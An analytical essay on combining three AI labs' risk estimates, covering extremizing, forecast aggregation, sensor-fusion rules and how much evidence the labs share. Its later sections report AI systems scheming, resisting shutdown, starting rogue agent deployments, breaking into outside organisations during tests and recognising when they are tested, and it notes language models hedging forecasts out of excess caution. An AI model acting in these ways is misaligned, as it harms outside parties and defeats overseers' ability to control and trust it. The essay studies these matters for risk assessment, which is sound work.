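For three experts, no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 56%, so knowing the prior helps modestly. The factors are much smaller than 3, which would be right for three labs with entirely separate evidence.

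A simpler game shows why. Suppose the adversary can choose only between experts with independent evidence and experts who all know the same thing. With three experts, a factor of *d* then achieves these shares of the possible improvement:

independent evidence: 1 − (3 − d)²/9

identical evidence: 1 − (d − 1)²

A plain average (d = 1) achieves 100% if the evidence is identical and 56% if it is independent. Full extremizing (d = 3) achieves 100% if the evidence is independent but −300% if it is identical, which means that the squared error is four times the prior's. The pooler loses much more by extremizing too much than by not extremizing at all. The best compromise is a factor of 1.5, which achieves 75% in both cases. In the full game the adversary has more options, and the best factor falls to 1.42.

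#### Where 1.73 comes from

For k experts, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

When k is large, the square root is close to √3 × k, so the top of the fraction is close to √3 × k² and the bottom is close to k². The factor therefore levels off at √3, or about 1.73, as k grows.

The √3 reflects the overlap that is worst for the pooler. Suppose that any two experts' estimates have a correlation of ρ. For a large group the best factor is then 1/ρ, and the inequalities in the proof guarantee a share of the possible improvement of about

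(2d − d²ρ) / (k(1 − ρ²))

If the correlation ρ is close to 0, extremizing works well. If ρ is close to 1, extremizing adds error, but under the condition experts can overlap that much only if each of them already knows a lot, so the estimate is still fairly good. The worst case is in between. For a factor of √3 (about 1.73), the worst correlation is 1/√3 (about 0.58), and √3 is also the best factor at that correlation, so any other factor has a lower guarantee.

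Neyman calls 1.73 the optimal factor in this game in a comment under *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that recommends the method. The paper's proof that no rule can beat its guarantee covers only the case of two experts, where the factor is 1.29. For larger groups, 1.73 is the best factor that the paper's proof of the guarantee supports.

#### Applying the factor to a risk

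The theorems concern estimates of a quantity, such as GDP growth, and the pooler extremizes their plain average. Doing this with small probabilities can give a negative result. The labs' mean is 5.7%, and moving it to 1.42 times its distance from a prior of 50% gives −13%. With that factor, any prior above about 19% gives a negative probability.

The forum post applies the factor to log odds instead, which always gives a valid probability, and its author reports good results on resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But the guarantees don't automatically carry over to log odds. According to the post, Neyman was unsure what the prior means in this setting and thought the factor should ultimately come from data. He also doubted that squared error is the right way to score a pooled probability. This doubt matters a lot for catastrophic risks, because a pooler who says 0.1% when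 the right answer is 1% makes a squared error of only 0.00008, even though those two probabilities justify different decisions in Neyman and Roughgarden's own hurricane example.

A fixed factor also doesn't account for how much the estimates differ. Neyman strongly suspects that poolers should extremize less when forecasts vary less, because experts who agree closely probably share more of their evidence. In the coin example, agreement likewise raised the probability of a shared flip.

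### Inferring the overlap from the spread

Satopää's aggregator in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* is meant to separate noise from differences in the forecasters' evidence, using a single set of forecasts and no record of past outcomes.

The aggregator relies on a limit to how much well-calibrated forecasters can disagree. Suppose one forecaster often says 1% or less and another often says 99% or more. If both are calibrated, each is wrong at most 1% of the time when they are this confident, so they can contradict each other this strongly on at most 2% of questions. If they do it more often, at least one of them is miscalibrated, and the aggregator treats the excess disagreement as noise.

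Below that limit, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from evidence and how much from noise, so the aggregator averages the results for every possible split, weighting each by how well it explains the forecasts. This is the coin calculation again, with weights from a model of the forecasters. The pooler must also supply the forecasters' common prior. Satopää's *Calculate the Revealed Aggregator of Probability Predictions* describes this prior as a prediction based on some of their common evidence. A regulator could use the public estimate as the prior, or a range of values if it is unsure.

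An example in the documentation on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the R programming language, combines five forecasts of 12.5%, 25%, 31.25%, 50% and 50%, with a prior of 50%. Their mean is 34%. The aggregator attributes about two-thirds of the disagreement to noise, but still extremizes heavily and gives 14%. Its 95% interval for the probability that someone with all the forecasters' evidence would give is 0.2% to 28%. Five forecasts are too few to estimate precisely how much evidence the forecasters share.

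#### How well it worked

Satopää tested the aggregator on forecasts of international events from a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The aggregator had about 20% lower squared error than a simple average and 10% to 25% lower squared error than other common methods. Almost all the improvement came from better calibration.

Those forecasters were often numerous and, unlike the labs, worked separately. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, 2022) used data from the same tournament to see when the method helps. They formed groups of ten and varied how many members came from the same team, where people could discuss their forecasts. When nearly all of them came from one team, the method was less accurate than a simple average of the forecasts' probits. Teammates have mostly the same information, so nearly all of their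 disagreement is noise, but the method always attributes some of it to different evidence and so extremizes.

With five forecasters, the aggregator improved accuracy about as much as averaging the probits did, and it did better only in larger groups. Satopää and colleagues explain that it assumes larger groups have more evidence in total, so it extremizes more as forecasters join. That would be a mistake if the additional forecasters were labs that had all read the same papers.

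For forecasts made long before the outcome, more of the gains came from correcting a shared bias than from combining different evidence, probably because little information had yet come out for some forecasters to notice and others to miss. Individual forecasts were too close to 50%, and the aggregator, which used a prior of 50%, happened to push them away from it. Labs judging a rare event don't necessarily have that bias, so the tournament may overstate how much the method would help them.

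### Borrowing a rule from sensor fusion

*State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that repeatedly send each other their current estimate of where something is and treat every message as new evidence. If they start with the same estimate, their calculated variance (a measure of uncertainty) is 144 times too small after ten messages, although neither has measured anything new. Three labs would make the same mistake if they published their estimates and kept updating on each other's.

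When engineers know that two estimates have independent errors, they add the precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. If they don't know how the errors are related, the most widely used solution, according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), is *covariance intersection*. For two estimates a and b of a single number, with variances A and B, the combined estimate c has variance C:

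1/C = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

c = C × (ω × a/A + (1 − ω) × b/B)

Here ω (omega) is a weight between 0 and 1. The ordinary formula for independent errors gives both estimates a weight of 1. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), both estimates have a variance of 1. The combined variance would be 1/2 if their errors were independent, but covariance intersection gives 1 for any ω, so the second estimate adds no precision.

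The method never double-counts because its weights add up to 1. As in a plain average, evidence behind both estimates counts exactly once in total, and evidence behind only one counts for less than it should. The combined variance is therefore never too small, whatever the true correlation, as long as neither original variance was too small. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states this condition, which is a serious one for the labs because the method doesn't correct a lab's overconfidence.

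The equivalent of covariance intersection for probabilities is a weighted average of the log odds, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights for the three labs give 4.7%, so covariance intersection provides an independent argument for the plain average. For a single number, however, the weight that minimizes the combined variance always puts everything on the more precise estimate, so combining the estimates adds no precision. With several numbers, the method can still gain some, for example when one radar is accurate from north to south and another from east to west. A regulator that thought one lab had much better evidence than the others would therefore use that lab's estimate alone.

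Covariance intersection is guaranteed not to overstate certainty, but it can still underestimate a risk, as it does when the labs have separate evidence of danger and the right answer is 54%. The guarantee therefore doesn't make the estimate cautious in the way a regulator would want.

Robotics also has a partial remedy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange *innovations* (the differences between what they measured and what they expected) instead of complete estimates, because innovations are closer to independent. The rule for labs without a common prior similarly requires them to report only how far their private evidence moved them.

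### What each approach gives for the three labs

The next table applies the approaches to estimates of 2%, 5% and 10%, using four reference points. The reference point is the public estimate if the regulator has one, and the prior otherwise. In the first row, entirely separate and practically identical evidence are equally likely, as above.

| Approach | Reference point 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
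| Average over the possible overlaps | 29% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case factor of 1.42, on probabilities | 7.6% | 5.9% | 3.9% | below zero |
| Worst-case factor of 1.42, on log odds | 8.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Satopää's aggregator isn't in the table because it needs a simulation, and with three forecasts the result would depend mostly on its built-in assumptions. It typically moves the average away from the reference point, so it would tend to raise the estimate with a reference point of 1% and lower it with one of 10%.

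With a reference point of 5% or 10%, the approaches all give between 2.8% and 5.9%, so a regulator with a 1% limit would block the step under any of them. The choice of approach matters much more with a reference point of 1%, where averaging over the overlaps gives 29% because it assigns even odds to the possibility that three labs have each found separate evidence of danger. Even odds may be too high if the labs run similar tests. A regulator that gave that possibility a probability of one in ten would get 9.6%, close to the worst-case answer on log odds.

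None of the approaches gives an estimate near 0.05%, even when the regulator uses 50% as the baseline. A pooler who doesn't know the overlap can justify extremizing slightly, but a factor of 2.5 would need positive evidence that the labs know different things.

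## What has happened when forecasts were extremized?

Researchers have tested extremizing on questions whose answers are now known. Many of the forecasts they used came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people and won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community.

The tests mostly measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

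### The Good Judgment Project

Baron and colleagues used forecasts that 1,973 people made in the project's first year. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the extremizing factor that gave each half's pooled forecasts the lowest Brier score. The last column of the table applies the same pooling method and factor to three labs whose estimates are 2%, 5% and 10%.

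| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after | The three labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.11% |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.53% |
| Non-experts | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 0.02% |
| Non-experts | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.10% |

Extremizing cut the Brier score by 9% to 29%, and the non-experts' mean went from the worst score to the best. The medians needed smaller extremizing factors than the means, as expected if random error distorts only the mean. Experts needed smaller factors than non-experts, presumably because they thought they were missing less information.

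These gains were measured in hindsight, because the researchers chose each factor to suit the questions on which they then scored it. They also left out a question that seemed misleading. Its mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, so extremizing would have made it worse. The best factor for a single question ranged from negative, when the outcome was very surprising, to extremely high, when it was unsurprising, so a figure like 2.43 is a compromise across many questions.

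In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues averaged forecasters' log odds and estimated a single extremizing factor for a set of geopolitical questions. The confidence interval for the best factor included 1.73, according to Jaime Sevilla's post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*.

### Forecasters who share information

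Some of the project's best forecasters worked in teams and shared what they found. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters "often requires very little or no extremizing". The paper attributes this to the forecasters knowing a lot and working together, so that each forecast already uses nearly everything the team knows. Sharing must matter more than knowledge here, because in the paper's model, more knowledge without more sharing slightly increases the extremizing needed.

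This summary of the project's experience doesn't include a fitted factor, but it agrees with the experiment on groups of ten in the previous section, where Satopää's aggregator did worse than a plain average when nearly all the members came from one team. It is also the human evidence closest to the labs' situation.

A test in the same paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers 44 superforecasters and 123 events from the tournament's second year, with between 17 and 34 forecasts per event. Of these events, 23 happened, so always forecasting 19% would have scored 0.152. Averaging the probabilities scored 0.132, and averaging either log odds or probits scored 0.128. The Gaussian partial information model, which estimates the overlap from the forecasts, scored 0.123. This model extremizes the average probit whenever the forecasts differ, so some extremizing helped even with superforecasters.

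The two findings are compatible because "very little" extremizing can still be better than none. A pool of 17 to 34 people may also include several teams, and people in different teams share less information than teammates do.

The gain was small, too. Extremizing a forecast from 80% to 90% reduces the squared error by 0.03 if the event happens and increases it by 0.17 if it doesn't. The model's total advantage over averaging log odds was about 0.6 across 123 events, so it would have disappeared if three such events had turned out the other way. But the model used no outcomes to decide how far to extremize, so hindsight can't explain its advantage.

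### Metaculus and the reference point

Sevilla compared pooling methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 36% of which resolved "yes". He also reported the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 5% to 0.1% raises the Brier score only from 0.90 to 1.00, but raises the log loss from 3.0 to 6.9.

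The table shows his results when recent forecasts got more weight. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor is the worst-case factor from the previous section, which is close to 1.73 for large groups.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50% by 1.55, the best factor in hindsight | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
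| Extremized from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Always 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

Extremizing from 50% lowered the Brier score by 0.005, and moving the reference point to 36% lowered it by another 0.005.

Sevilla admits that using 36% is "slightly misleading", because nobody knew the figure until the questions had resolved. He checked how much the proportion varied by resampling the resolved questions and by tracking it over time, and found weak evidence that it was stable. If so, someone pooling forecasts could have used the proportion from earlier questions.

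Irreversible steps have no such record. A commenter under the post suggested substituting either an earlier pooled forecast on the same question or the average forecast of people who have practised giving calibrated probabilities but know little about the subject. Sevilla replied that he would like to see such experiments. If the labs gave estimates every year, last year's pooled estimate could serve as a reference point, although it would already include some private evidence that the labs still hold.

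### Factors chosen in hindsight

Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some extremizing factor would have improved them, but the same factor may not improve later forecasts. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were underconfident by 22% before 2020 but by only 4% in the period that followed, so a factor that suited the early questions would have been too large for the later ones. One rolling test fitted the factor to the latest 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from a plain average of log odds.

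Sevilla shares this worry about overfitting, and he recommended Neyman and Roughgarden's factor because it comes from a theorem rather than from the data. On the Metaculus questions, it did almost exactly as well as the best factor in hindsight. That is good evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't show that the factor will suit other forecasters. Forecasts on the early Metaculus questions in his sample were too cautious, and almost any moderate factor would have improved them.

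Baron and colleagues also recalculated their factors leaving out one question at a time. The factors barely changed, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.09, so no single question was responsible for the result. But every question came from the same year and the same pool of forecasters.

### Pools of language models

Extremizing can also be tested on forecasts from language models, which share far more of their evidence. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, and runs of one model differ only by chance and in what they look up. If extremizing works only by combining different evidence, it should improve these pooled forecasts very little.

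*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents research a question separately and each give a probability. They tested it on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of future events once the outcomes are known. A single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, where lower is better. Extremizing the average by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

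Extremizing helped because the models were too cautious, not because they had different evidence. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, and suspect that training on human feedback causes this. A model might give 60% when 85% would be right, or avoid certainty because "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". Extremizing corrects this however much evidence the forecasts share, because each forecast is too cautious on its own.

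The correction they used is a form of *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the log odds by one number and can add another. They also let the data choose the numbers:

| Source of the correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1140 |
| Fixed factor of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Fitted to the other questions in the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

Fitting the correction to a different benchmark lost nearly half of the gain. A correction fitted to the same benchmark can also look better than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits Platt scaling to all the forecasts except the one being corrected, but warns that these can include forecasts made on other dates for the same question, so its estimates may be optimistic.

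#### A correction that stopped working

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried the same correction, Platt scaling, on forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had access to web search. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. This time Platt scaling made the Brier score 1.68% worse, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.57%.

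One possible reason is that the newer forecaster hedged less. Its instructions asked for calibrated forecasts and warned that scoring would penalize overconfidence. Another possible reason is random error. When Yuan and colleagues asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the sum of the two answers was typically off from 100% by about 22 percentage points. Averaging cancels some of that error, but extremizing amplifies it along with the evidence. Platt scaling made these inconsistencies worse.

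A method that used the reasoning behind the forecasts did better than any formula. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to reconcile forecasts on related questions, and it cut the Brier score by 9.3%. The improvement fell to 2.7% when they gave the model only the questions and probabilities. Alur and colleagues found something similar with a supervising agent that looked for disagreements among the forecasts and searched for facts to settle them. It scored 0.1125, slightly better than the plain average, while a supervisor that only read the forecasts and gave its own answer did worse, at 0.1168. A regulator might likewise learn more by asking why one lab says 2% and another 10% than by choosing an extremizing factor.

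#### Why more models add little

If the models had separate evidence, each additional model should keep improving the pooled forecast. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 70 language-model forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. In each group, they set aside the most accurate forecaster and checked whether some combination of weaker ones could match it. The best rule for combining forecasts succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups with two forecasters, 12 with three, and 11 with either four or five.

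One of the rules Peng and colleagues tested adds up the forecasters' log odds with weights fitted to past questions. The weights don't have to sum to one, so the rule can extremize if that fits the past questions better. The pooled forecast was at least as accurate as both of its members for 91% of pairs, compared with 61% for a plain average of log odds. But the fitted weights can also favour the better model, so the gain may not come from extremizing. The rule was no more likely than the plain average to match the calibration of the group's best forecaster. The paper also split related sub-questions at random between fitting and testing, which probably makes every fitted rule look better than it is.

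*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) finds that the strongest models' forecasts are tightly correlated, so a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what an equally skilled but different model would add. With five forecasts per question, spreading them over four models worked best. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives the usual reason such crowds help, that averaging cancels partly independent errors. This is a reason to average more forecasts, but not to extremize the average.

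### A newer result for human forecasters

Alur and colleagues also applied their correction to the superforecasters' predictions on the same benchmark. The best factor in hindsight was 1.72, almost the same as the theoretical √3. For their own system it was 2.27.

A factor of 1.72 is far from "little or no extremizing". The difference could arise because superforecasters who answer separately have more private evidence than a team that discusses each question. It could also come from the questions, since the researchers used a single benchmark and found the factor after the answers were known. Superforecasters' skill alone doesn't determine how far to extremize their average.

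The older extremizing factors may also be out of date, because the Good Judgment Project's first forecasters had no language model to consult. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same always-available source. If that makes their forecasts more alike, the factors that suited forecasters in 2011 would be too large for today's forecasters.

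### What carries over to one irreversible step

The effect of sharing information should carry over to forecasts of catastrophes, because it depends on what the forecasters know, whatever the event. Three labs that know the same things have little evidence left to combine. Hedging could also carry over, and it would justify extremizing even if the labs shared all their evidence. But researchers detected the language models' hedging by comparing thousands of forecasts with outcomes, and the labs have no comparable record on catastrophes.

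The size of the factor doesn't transfer well to small risks, because most of the improvement in these tests came from forecasts in the middle of the scale. Alur and colleagues found the largest gains on forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its squared error by only 0.000024, so a factor can have an excellent average score and still be quite wrong for risks of a few percent.

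As the previous section showed, mistakes about small risks barely change the squared error, and the more dangerous of two mistakes can even get the better Brier score. Suppose the right estimate for the three labs' step is 2%. The labs' plain average of 4.7% overstates it by a factor of 2.3, while extremizing by 2.5 gives 0.05%, which understates it by a factor of 37. A regulator that blocks steps with a risk above 1% would wrongly allow this one if it relied on the extremized estimate. Yet 0.05% has the better expected Brier score, because it is closer to 2% in percentage points. This holds whenever the right estimate is below about 2.4%. Under the log loss, the plain average is better if the right estimate is above about 1%.

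An extremizing factor that is right on average is also less useful to someone who will apply it only once. The Good Judgment Project could accept making a few forecasts worse because extremizing improved many others. A regulator judging an irreversible step has no later forecasts to offset a bad one.

The labs could build part of the missing record by forecasting less serious events that resolve within months, such as whether a new model will get around a particular safeguard in testing. Suppose their average forecast was 4.7% on each of 200 such questions. About nine of the events should happen if the plain average is right, but only about one if the average should be extremized away from 50% by a factor of 1.73. This test would show whether these forecasters are too cautious about unlikely events, though their errors on a catastrophe could differ.

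## How much of their evidence do the AI labs share?

By late 2026 the leading AI labs could read the same published research, had let several of the same outside testers examine their models, and could exchange some confidential findings under a formal agreement. They also ran unreleased models for months at a time and kept much of what they learned from them private. How much the labs' evidence overlaps depends on the weight each kind of evidence has in a lab's estimate, so counting shared documents isn't enough to measure it. For example, one transcript of an unreleased model deceiving its overseers could change a lab's estimate more than a hundred papers that every lab has read.

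### What the labs tell each other

Much of the sharing between AI labs needs no agreement. A lab that releases a model usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Other labs can also test the released model themselves.

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) lists what Anthropic tested for, including flattering users, trying to avoid shutdown, helping with misuse, and being able to undermine safety evaluations. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

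This made each lab's in-house tests partly shared evidence, but only for models that were already public. OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5 by the time the two companies published their results in August, so its rivals were reading about models it had already replaced.

The main confidential channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). Elon Musk's xAI isn't a member. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. These capabilities include helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

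The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. These help a lab stop outsiders misusing its models, but give it little evidence about whether a rival's next model would escape control. Sharing is voluntary, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and in May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage it. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't work out how the members would enforce the agreement, because its full text isn't public.

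Through the Forum, two labs can learn of a confidential finding that the third doesn't know about, and the formula for shared evidence counts that finding twice. If the regulator knows that only two of the labs belong to the Forum, it should assume that those two share more evidence with each other than either shares with the third.

### One tester, several labs

Labs also use the same outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that its o3 model, including early versions, had been tested by the US AI Safety Institute, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in its *Featured Research* among the companies that have given it access. Apollo Research specialises in tests for *scheming*, in which a model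 secretly works against its developer.

Labs can share a tester without sharing their evidence with each other. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it wrote a private report for each company and a public one about the industry. Each company decided which of its confidential facts could appear in the public report, and could have quietly dropped out before approving any. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

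METR's staff saw evidence from four companies, while each company saw its own private report and the public one. METR publicly concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust. A lab reading the public report learns something about its rivals as a group but may not learn which had the worst results.

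In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, the team has six members and uses company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

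OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four as credible partners but argues the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. METR's first assessment there covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward). Apollo has a team of six for four months, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

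These arrangements give METR access to two rival companies, so it could probably estimate the overlap in their evidence better than either company could. The companies will have more evidence in common only when evaluators publish their findings.

#### The same blind spot

Using the same tester can also make labs wrong together. Suppose a test always passes a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones. Three labs apply it to similar models, which are either all safe or all dangerous, and all three models pass. If the test's misses are unrelated, each pass halves the odds of danger, and the three together cut them to an eighth. But if the test misses all three dangerous models whenever it misses one, the second and third passes add nothing, and the odds fall only by half. A pooler who treats the passes as independent evidence would then put the odds of danger four times too low, even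 if the labs never exchanged results.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. If several labs rely on good results from such tests, they share this blind spot. Their evidence also has a shared weakness if their models recognise that they are being tested.

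### What each lab keeps to itself

Anthropic says it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even METR's embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

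METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research gives the clearest measure of what a lab keeps private. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with staff. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

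Rivals could still read the main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. Publishing that conclusion shared part of the evidence behind it, because a rival that trusts METR can raise its estimate of how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive, even though it doesn't know what caused the acceleration. But the rival can't check METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

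Public summaries can also leave out a lot. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The two versions don't contradict each other, but METR concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall.

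In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organisations had access to the same private information but interpreted it differently. Labs that share all their evidence could therefore still give different estimates, and someone pooling those estimates might mistake the difference for a sign of private evidence.

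Outsiders' surprise is another rough guide to how much the labs know privately. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He writes that the released models alone could support the argument that the rate of progress hadn't changed, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. METR's result didn't surprise Mowshowitz, because people at the labs had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. Public hints from a lab's staff can therefore reveal some of its private evidence before the data come out.

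### How long findings stay private

Labs eventually disclose many of their findings, so one measure of privacy is how long they take to do so. The next table gives some cases from 2026.

| Finding | When it arose | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's joint assessment of internal agents at four companies | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | Nine weeks after the assessment period ended |
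| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (the attack), 26 August (full reports) | Three days, then six weeks |
| Anthropic finished training an unreleased model, "Model 2" | July | 5 November | Three to four months |
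| Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration | August | 5 November | Two to three months |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's disclosure. The delay runs from the first breach, so it includes any time before Anthropic noticed it. An incident isn't private evidence until the lab notices it, because until then it can't affect anyone's estimate.

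The Hugging Face attack shows that an incident can be public while important details about it stay private. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. For those four days, OpenAI's own view of the risk didn't yet account for the most important fact about the attack. The details stayed private until 26 August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports.

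According to provisional dates for two other incidents, OpenAI learned in August of a June intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal and told the government on 10 September, and in September Google confirmed an incident from a May test. If those dates are right, OpenAI knew of the intrusion for between ten days and six weeks before it told the government. Had a regulator collected the labs' risk estimates in late August, only OpenAI's could have taken the intrusion into account.

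A three-month delay is long compared with the pace of development. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* So when outsiders learned Model 2 existed, Anthropic had already trained two newer models. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, which suggests that some private evidence takes years to become public.

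Incidents probably become public faster than training details, because they can have victims who disclose them. If a lab finds an alarming tendency in its own model that has had no effect outside the company, there are no outside victims to disclose it.

### Does one lab's finding apply to another's models?

The overlap counts evidence that two labs have both used. But their separate findings can also contain the same information, and the pooler has to allow for this too.

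Findings about one lab's models vary in how well they carry over to another's. Anthropic describes a study that used more than 300,000 scenarios to force models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of the scenarios, and so did models from the same company. A lab that learns how its own model handles conflicting instructions therefore learns little about its rivals' models.

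Abilities seem to carry over better between labs' models. In December 2024, Apollo Research tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal (*Scheming research*). In the breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI, both labs' models attacked real organisations during security tests. That suggests a general problem with giving capable agents such tests, although the two companies could also have made similar mistakes in setting them up.

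Suppose each of the three labs separately finds that its model breaks out of tests. This could be a general result of how all the labs train their models, or a problem specific to each lab. Before the findings, the two explanations are equally likely. If the problem is general, each lab has a 90% chance of finding it. If it isn't, each lab has a 20% chance of finding something similar. Each finding multiplies the odds that the problem is general by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. One finding raises its probability from 50% to 82%, two raise it to 95%, and three raise it to 99%.

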